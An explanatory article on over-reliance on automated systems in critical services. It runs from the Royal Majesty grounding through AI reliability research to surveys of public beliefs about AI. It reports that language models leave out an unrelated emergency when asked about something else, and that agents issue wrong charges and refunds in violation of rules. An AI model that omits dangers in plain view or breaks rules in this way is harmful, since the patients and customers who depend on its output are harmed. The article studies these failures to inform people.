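# Public misunderstanding of AI's limits and over-reliance on automated systems in critical services

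## Automated systems in critical services and how people come to misuse them

Over-reliance on automation means depending on an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Reliability is how consistently a system gives the right result under stated conditions, so a system that sometimes succeeds at very hard tasks may still be unreliable. People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, when they ignore or switch off a system that would have done better than they did. Both errors do the most harm in critical services, whose interruption quickly endangers life or the working of society, such as electricity, water, transport, emergency response and hospital care. Researchers have studied these errors for decades in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms, and much of the vocabulary now used for artificial intelligence (AI) comes from that work.

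### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, at about noon on June 9, 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next night it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody but caused about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

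Fifty-two minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver came loose at its connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current, so as an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest, the map on the bridge console kept showing it on its planned track. This lasted about 33 and a half hours by the logged times, though the NTSB's text says more than 34.

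The receiver had several ways to warn of the problem, but each failed for a different reason. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and from then on displayed "SOL" and "DR" (no satellite solution, dead reckoning) in small letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The receiver marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, had not programmed it to read that mark. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without a fix to send blank fields or an unchanging position, while the receiver's designers, at Raytheon, expected any connected device to check the mark. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal that such a receiver had switched to dead reckoning, but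 the NTSB still held that STN Atlas should have made its autopilot read the mark.

The remaining safeguard was in the autopilot, which kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm whenever that estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 meters. This check is sensible as long as the receiver has satellites. Once the cable had come loose, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed instrument as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound.

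The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the paper chart had the same error. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which uses signals from land-based radio stations. When the crew checked it after the grounding, it showed the true position. Two officers testified that they had compared the two instruments during the voyage, and the chief officer put the difference on the last afternoon at only about a mile. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking, since regular comparison should have exposed the growing gap.

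There were also warning signs outside the window. On the last evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it, and he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably one marking a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had because, he later explained, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning at its usual setting of three meters of water under the keel, but it was still at its harbor setting of zero.

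### Complacency and automation bias

The NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of probable cause. "Overreliance" here covers two distinct failings.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for. The officers were complacent in this sense when they read coordinates off the GPS receiver hour after hour without taking in the letters beside them or properly comparing the position with the Loran-C. The term does not imply laziness. GPS had worked well on the ship for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that a second source was unnecessary. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so the officers had also learned to wait for it. When a fault has a low base rate, meaning it rarely occurs, someone who checks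 for it almost always finds nothing, and checking comes to seem pointless.

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. The second officer had other evidence (a missing buoy, unfamiliar lights and discolored water ahead), but he gave the map display more weight than all of it. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

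A complacent supervisor fails to check, while a biased one has the contrary evidence and discounts it. The two problems need different remedies. A rule that officers compare GPS with Loran-C every half hour would have addressed the complacency, but one more report from the lookouts probably wouldn't have changed the second officer's mind. Complacency and bias are still closely related. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observed that researchers had typically treated them separately and proposed a single model of both, based on attention. Their review found complacency mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, a finding that rests largely on experiments. The Royal Majesty fits that pattern rather poorly, and its case suggests that having too little to do can be as bad as having too much. The sea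 was calm and the visibility good, and the autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest.

Each failing tends to produce a different kind of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officers took a silent alarm to mean that the ship was on course. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system despite evidence against it. A fair example is when the master was told that the ship had passed a buoy, based on the GPS, though the buoy had not been seen.

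The NTSB also described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop". Watch officers once worked out the ship's position from landmarks and instruments, but now they watch a machine do it. People who supervise a machine in this way can fall out of the loop, meaning that they lose situation awareness, or current knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. None of the officers on this ship knew that their receiver had changed its method, so they had no reason to wonder which way the wind was pushing them.

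Over-reliance is different from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, in which a person accepts a wrong output or delegates a decision that a person should have made. Trust is a state of mind that guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, so someone can over-rely on a system without trusting it much. The usual goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. A navigator with calibrated trust would have steered by GPS on most days but stopped when "DR" appeared on the screen.

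### Kinds of automation, and how much of the task they take

The Royal Majesty's autopilot was fixed-rule automation, which carries out instructions that engineers wrote in advance, and people would not now call it AI. Water utilities depend on the same kind of automation, such as a controller that starts a pump when the level in a tank falls below a set mark. Such controllers are part of operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. An engineer can in principle read the rules and work out what the system will do, but the mismatch between Raytheon and STN Atlas shows that two sets of reasonable rules can together produce behavior that neither set of engineers foresaw.

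A trained predictive model gets its rules from data rather than having people write them. A grid operator might use one to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from past weather and consumption. The training process estimates from these records how a cold evening, for example, affects the load on the network. The forecasts can become less accurate as the world comes to differ from the training data, a problem called model drift. If thousands of households install solar panels, the old relationship between sunshine and demand no longer holds, but the model will go on producing forecasts that look the same as before.

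A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and produces answers in ordinary language. Chatbots and most AI agents are built on such models. A hospital might use a language model to draft a discharge summary from a patient's notes. Because the output is prose, it is hard to check at a glance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it can be partly correct, and that language models often present fabricated content in the same fluent, confident style as facts. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. A water utility could set one to read fault reports, look up each pump's repair history and send out a crew. A wrong inference at the start can affect every later step, possibly before anyone has read any of the agent's output.

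The kind of machine is only half of the description. The other half is how much of the task it takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so that designers need a basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages, and a machine can do any of them to any extent, from not at all to completely:

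| Stage | On the Royal Majesty | In a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | GPS receiver, compass and speed instrument supply readings | Monitors record pulse and blood pressure |
| Analyzing it | Autopilot compares the ship's position with the planned track | Software estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate |
| Choosing an action | Autopilot selects a steering correction | Software recommends a treatment |
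| Carrying it out | Autopilot steers the ship | A pump changes the dose |

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, across four stages of gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. On the Royal Majesty the machine did nearly everything, so the officers had to supervise and, if necessary, take over quickly. The degree of automation doesn't depend on the kind of technology. The simple tank controller has almost no intelligence but automates all four stages. A language model that summarizes sensor readings for an engineer automates only the analysis, but if it is also given authority to close a valve, it automates the action as well.

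### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard classification in their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. They define use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence that decision, but it is difficult to predict because people differ widely and the factors interact extensively.

Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is under-reliance, the neglect of automation that would help. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it will sound about once for a real fault and about 100 times when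 there is none. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will probably also ignore it when a fault is real.

Misuse and disuse of automation can occur together. The letters "SOL" and "DR" had often appeared on the Royal Majesty during brief, harmless losses of signal, and the NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. If so, telling the crew to trust machines less would not have helped much, because they were already neglecting the one display that was right while relying too heavily on the one that was wrong.

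Abuse, the last category, shifts responsibility away from the operator. It occurs when designers automate a function, and managers deploy it, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned summary of the paper, includes the example of a transit-train collision to which a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed. Much of the Royal Majesty case also belongs here. The receiver was installed out of sight of the console, the external alarm was left unconnected, and the officers learned the system on the job, without a formal course or test. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the cruise line's training and the system's design as well as the officers' conduct. Abuse also leads to misuse, which is a reason to be wary of any account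 of an accident that considers only the person on watch.

### From a system's limits to harm

The events off Nantucket followed a sequence that recurs wherever people supervise machines. A system has limits, and people's beliefs about those limits influence how far they rely on it. As they rely on it, they check it less. Eventually it fails, and the consequences depend on whether anyone notices in time and can still do the job by hand.

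"The public" here includes buyers, managers, officials and jurors as well as consumers, because the beliefs of people who never operate a system also matter. Majesty Cruise Line could have bought classroom and simulator training from STN Atlas and did not. Its managers told watch officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not tell them how. Officials had not yet adopted an international performance standard for integrated bridge systems like the one on the ship, and no rule required the training. After an accident, a court may ask jurors whether it was reasonable to depend on a machine, and their answer will draw on their own ideas of what such machines can do.

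People who overestimate an automated system do not always stop checking it, and missed checks do not always cause harm. A nurse may overrate a piece of software and still double-check the dose because hospital procedure requires it. People may also skip checks for other reasons, as when an engineer knows a model's weaknesses but the shift is short of staff. Each of these links therefore needs its own evidence. A survey can show that people overestimate chatbots without showing that anyone has stopped checking their output, and a laboratory experiment can show that people miss failures without showing how often this causes harm in a working power station.

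Accident reports are useful because they follow the whole chain of events in a real case, but investigators write them only when something has gone wrong, so they leave out the voyages on which GPS kept a tired officer from running aground. Incident counts have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents. This is decent evidence that the problem is real and persistent, but it can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because nobody files a report when a person relies on a machine and the machine is right.

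## Where AI systems fail even when they perform well on average

A system's capability, meaning the hardest task it can sometimes do, is a poor guide to its reliability. The controller on a water tank has almost no capability but is very reliable. The best AI agents of late 2026 can finish a software task that would take a skilled person more than three working days, but may fail the same task on the next attempt.

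### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Evaluators give an agent many tasks, record how long human experts need for each, and fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this horizon at up to 27 hours for the best public models. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take human experts 27 hours.

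Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the figures were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of about 14, although METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the next month. If the ratio for the current best models is in this range, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to an extrapolated horizon of roughly two to five hours at 80%.

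One failure in five is still far too many for most work in a critical service. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve to 99% doesn't help much either. On a logistic curve, the step from 50% to 99% is about 3.3 times as long as the step from 50% to 80%, measured in the logarithm of task length. With the ratios above, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of anywhere from 16 seconds to six minutes. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range.

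The horizons are also uncertain, because they depend on a limited number of human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimated pace of improvement hardly changed.

A system with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who could identify the first group in advance could safely hand over those tasks. Much of the trouble with AI reliability arises because they are hard to identify.

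METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a computer can score the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October figure as 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, called the 25% rate a 75% failure rate. That is a bit harsh, since an agent that needs some help may still save time.

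*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares in-house data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). These ratios probably overstate the gap, because METR measured about 26.7 hours in November at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter. But even a two-hour horizon would be far longer than 12 minutes, so buyers shouldn't assume that a benchmark horizon will carry over to their own work.

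### Unfamiliar inputs and model drift

A model may be unreliable on inputs unlike its training examples, such as weather data from a freak heat wave. Inputs can change suddenly, as when a supplier's software starts sending dates in a new format, or gradually, a problem known as model drift.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with sudden changes. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on the 165 assistant tasks in GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They renamed fields, changed data formats and, in a separate test, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well as on the unaltered tasks. This is a strength, but the changes were moderate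 and covered only some of those that agents meet in practice.

The rate of drift depends on how fast the world around a particular model changes, so a general figure would not be very useful. The operator has to keep comparing the model's forecasts with what happened. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators repeat their tests over time, since an agent's performance can decline without visible signs.

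### Rare events

A model can learn little about an event that appears only twice in its training data, but this barely lowers its average score. Suppose a dangerous pressure surge occurs in one hour out of 10,000. A model that always predicts normal operation will be right 99.99% of the time and miss every surge.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Rabanser and colleagues ran 191 tasks five times each under ordinary conditions, or 955 runs per model. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model fails less than about once in 300 runs, and the evidence for that would be slightly weaker than the formula implies because repeated runs of one task are not independent. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic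 error per billion flight hours.

An average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. On 26 τ-bench tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But 26 tasks are too few to show how often serious violations would occur across a million customer calls.

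### Invented answers and misplaced confidence

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, and a made-up pressure rating for a valve can be as likely a sequence of words as the true one. How often models make up such details depends on how obscure the question is, whether the model can look up the answer, and whether it may decline to reply, so a single error rate for "AI in 2026" would mean little.

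None of the twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues used separates invented information from other errors. The closest evidence in their results is that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench. These errors are not necessarily inventions, but they are similarly hard to spot because each is one wrong number in an otherwise competent conversation.

Invented answers would do less harm if models marked them as doubtful. A model has good calibration if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. A model that succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to find the 20 failures.

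Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. So recent models are better at estimating how often they fail than at recognizing which answers are wrong, but a supervisor deciding what to check needs them to recognize the wrong answers.

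Faulty tests had also made some models look more overconfident than they were. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, and a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Calibration scores rose clearly once the researchers excluded these tasks.

### Omitting what nobody asked about

An AI system can also do exactly what its user asked and fail to mention a danger in plain view. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest. Four language models received each case under different instructions. When told to report all significant findings, they mentioned the emergency almost every time.

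When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the emergency in 48% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, mentioned it in fewer than 10%, but they no longer represent current systems well. When strictly instructed to report only the nodule, every model left out the emergency in every case.

It is fair to say the models were just following instructions when the instruction was strict. I would not say the same of the ordinary instruction, because a doctor who asks about a nodule still wants to hear that the patient may be dying.

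Shin replies that people also miss things because of what they were told to look for, and cites an earlier experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla inserted into the image. People therefore can't safely be relied on to catch what a model misses. A radiologist looking for nodules with a model that also looks for nodules may miss the same emergency as the model.

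The cases were artificial, and language models judged the answers, although two judges agreed closely. Omissions were less common in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. Across all of Shin's experiments, which covered seven models, the gap ranged from minimal to complete. One leading model reliably reported dangers despite a narrow instruction, so the failure is not inevitable. In a small test of 24 scenarios, a separate model told to look for anything missing restored every omitted finding. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it scores only the hazards the model was told to find.

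### Different answers to the same question

AI agents often give different results when they repeat a task. Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small rounding differences and changes in server load can alter a word, and one different word early on can lead an agent to approach the task differently.

Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency by running each task five times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which makes sense because a supervisor can plan around a predictable failure. All the models had low consistency, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

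A vendor's demonstration can show that an AI agent is able to do a task, but not that it will work on every shift, as a dispatcher or nurse needs it to. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 99.97% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time.

Rewording a request can also change the result. The researchers gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Many models did worse on the paraphrases, though the latest showed modest improvement. Oddly, the same models handled broken tools well.

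### How small errors compound

Many jobs in critical services are procedures in which every step has to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole procedure right is the product of the chances for each step. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete a 50-step procedure correctly about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it would do so about 95% of the time.

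| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real agents don't closely fit a model in which the chance of failure is the same small amount in every minute of a task. Under that model, an agent's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about 5.5 and 14. Much of the difference probably arises because some tasks are too hard for an agent and others are easy for it, whatever their length. Inferring the failure rate of each step from success on whole tasks is also risky. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that this inference requires the early part of a long task to go just as it would in a shorter one. That assumption failed in a controlled experiment, though only with two models and one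 family of tasks.

The table understates the success rate when errors cluster. Suppose a system misreads one procedure in 100, gets all 50 of its steps wrong, and does the other 99 procedures perfectly. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of the procedures succeed instead of 61%. But shared errors make double-checking less reliable. Two independent systems that each err 1% of the time will both err in only one case in 10,000, while two copies of one model may both err in one case in 100. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty had this weakness because it compared two position estimates that relied on the same compass.

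Error recovery also makes an agent more likely to finish a long task. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. But it can only repair mistakes that it notices and that can be undone. It can't take back a drug dose that a patient has already received, for example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that leading systems still struggled with in February.

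### Which failure rates are falling

AI is improving fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the error rate per step fell at the same pace, it would drop from 1% to 0.1% in about a year, raising the success rate of a 50-step procedure from 61% to 95%. According to OpenAI's in-house figures, reported by EconoTimes, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

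Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in their overall reliability score on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and compliance with rules improved most, while consistency and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models may do better, but two years of rapid gains in accuracy had not fixed these problems.

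AI performance also lags on work that is hard to score automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

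## What people believe about AI and how those beliefs go wrong

Few people who rely on an AI system have seen test results for it. They judge it by their general idea of AI and by the answers they happen to have seen, and either can mislead them. Some people expect too much of AI and some too little, and the same person can do both on different tasks.

### What people know about chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They published the full data, which *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt, only 28% of respondents chose the correct option, that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it was following a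 script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human was writing each answer.

Random guessing among four options would have produced about 25% correct answers, but it would also have spread the wrong answers evenly, so the 45% probably reflects a real belief. Regular users did no better than everyone else (27% answered correctly and 44% chose the database).

A database doesn't make up entries, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as one has little reason to suspect that it invented a valve's pressure rating. This view is partly right, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but the model still writes the answer itself. Another third of respondents thought AI learns to write from rules that programmers wrote down. Someone who believes this may wrongly expect a chatbot to fail at anything its programmers did not foresee and to behave predictably the rest of the time.

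People can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing how they work. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 74% agreed that a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53% said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which may inflate both figures. But 68% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, so this tendency can't fully explain the results.

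In the same survey, only 40% said they knew what AI "hallucinating" means, the usual term for inventing information. In the Searchlight data, 51% picked the right meaning from a list. So the public looks less informed when asked about jargon than when asked whether AI can be wrong.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, drawn from an opt-in online sample with quotas, which is weaker than a random sample. While 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, the average respondent correctly judged 48% of 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. That score is close to what guessing would produce if respondents had to choose one or the other, but it would mean something different if they could answer "don't know".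 The comparison with daily users is more informative, because 82% of them said they understood the basics but their average score was 49%.

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge also depend on how the answer options are worded. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 70% of Americans called themselves "somewhat" or "extremely" knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac (2026) used more demanding options in March, and 45% said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount", about the same as the 47% a year earlier.

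Respondents may have different technologies in mind. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) asked which technology people first think of when they hear "AI". Robots and science fiction came first at 8%, ahead of generative AI and language models at 6%.

### What people think AI does better than humans

Americans generally rate AI below people, as Gallup found for every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Between those years, the share who said AI does worse fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people said it does "about as well". The share who said AI does "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

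People rate AI more highly when the question is about thinking in general. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked 1,110 US adults to compare AI with humans. On questions requiring factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. Opinion was about even on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse) and favored humans on creativity (25% better, 37% worse).

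YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, from an earlier poll, compared AI with people who do each task professionally:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
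| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

Most of these answers are hard to mark right or wrong, because AI often outperforms professionals at some parts of a job and fails at others. A correct belief about AI's average performance can also lead to a bad decision. For example, someone who rightly thinks AI translates well may still accept a mistranslated drug dose.

### Judging a machine as one would judge a person

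People rarely test a system on everything they will use it for, so they infer what it can do from the few things they have seen it do. This works fairly well for judging other people, since someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make the same inference about language models. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

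For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. Vafa and colleagues used that model to predict people's expectations, then compared those expectations with how eight AI models actually performed. The two sometimes differed sharply. After seeing Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it would get a piece of basic arithmetic right, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Llama-2 also tracked the positions of players in a soccer match and then failed on an almost identical problem.

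A more capable model can give worse results in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly conclude that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that B is good for all mathematics, they will get more wrong answers from B.

Vafa and colleagues also reported that, when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, their score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score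 of the eight models, 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

That difference is tiny and comes from a sample of 500 question pairs, so it is fairly weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The overall level of the scores is more worrying. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. All eight models scored near 0.38, which means people would give each model a bit over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails.

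*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people overestimate AI agents relative to themselves and expect an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people project human notions of difficulty onto language models. All of this research used older models, and current ones would answer many of the old questions correctly. But their abilities are still uneven, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, so a user who reasons about a model as if it were a person will often misjudge which tasks it can do.

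### Mistaking length for accuracy

A user who can't judge an answer's content may judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants knew little about the topics, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

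The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that did not reach the reader.

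In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and their judgments improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

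Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, and participants could not have known that the set was unusually hard. The difficulty of the questions does not explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length across the same questions. The experiment is less informative about fluency, since even the short explanations were in fluent English.

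### Knowing less and wanting AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) reported that, across seven studies, people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. They argued that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works.

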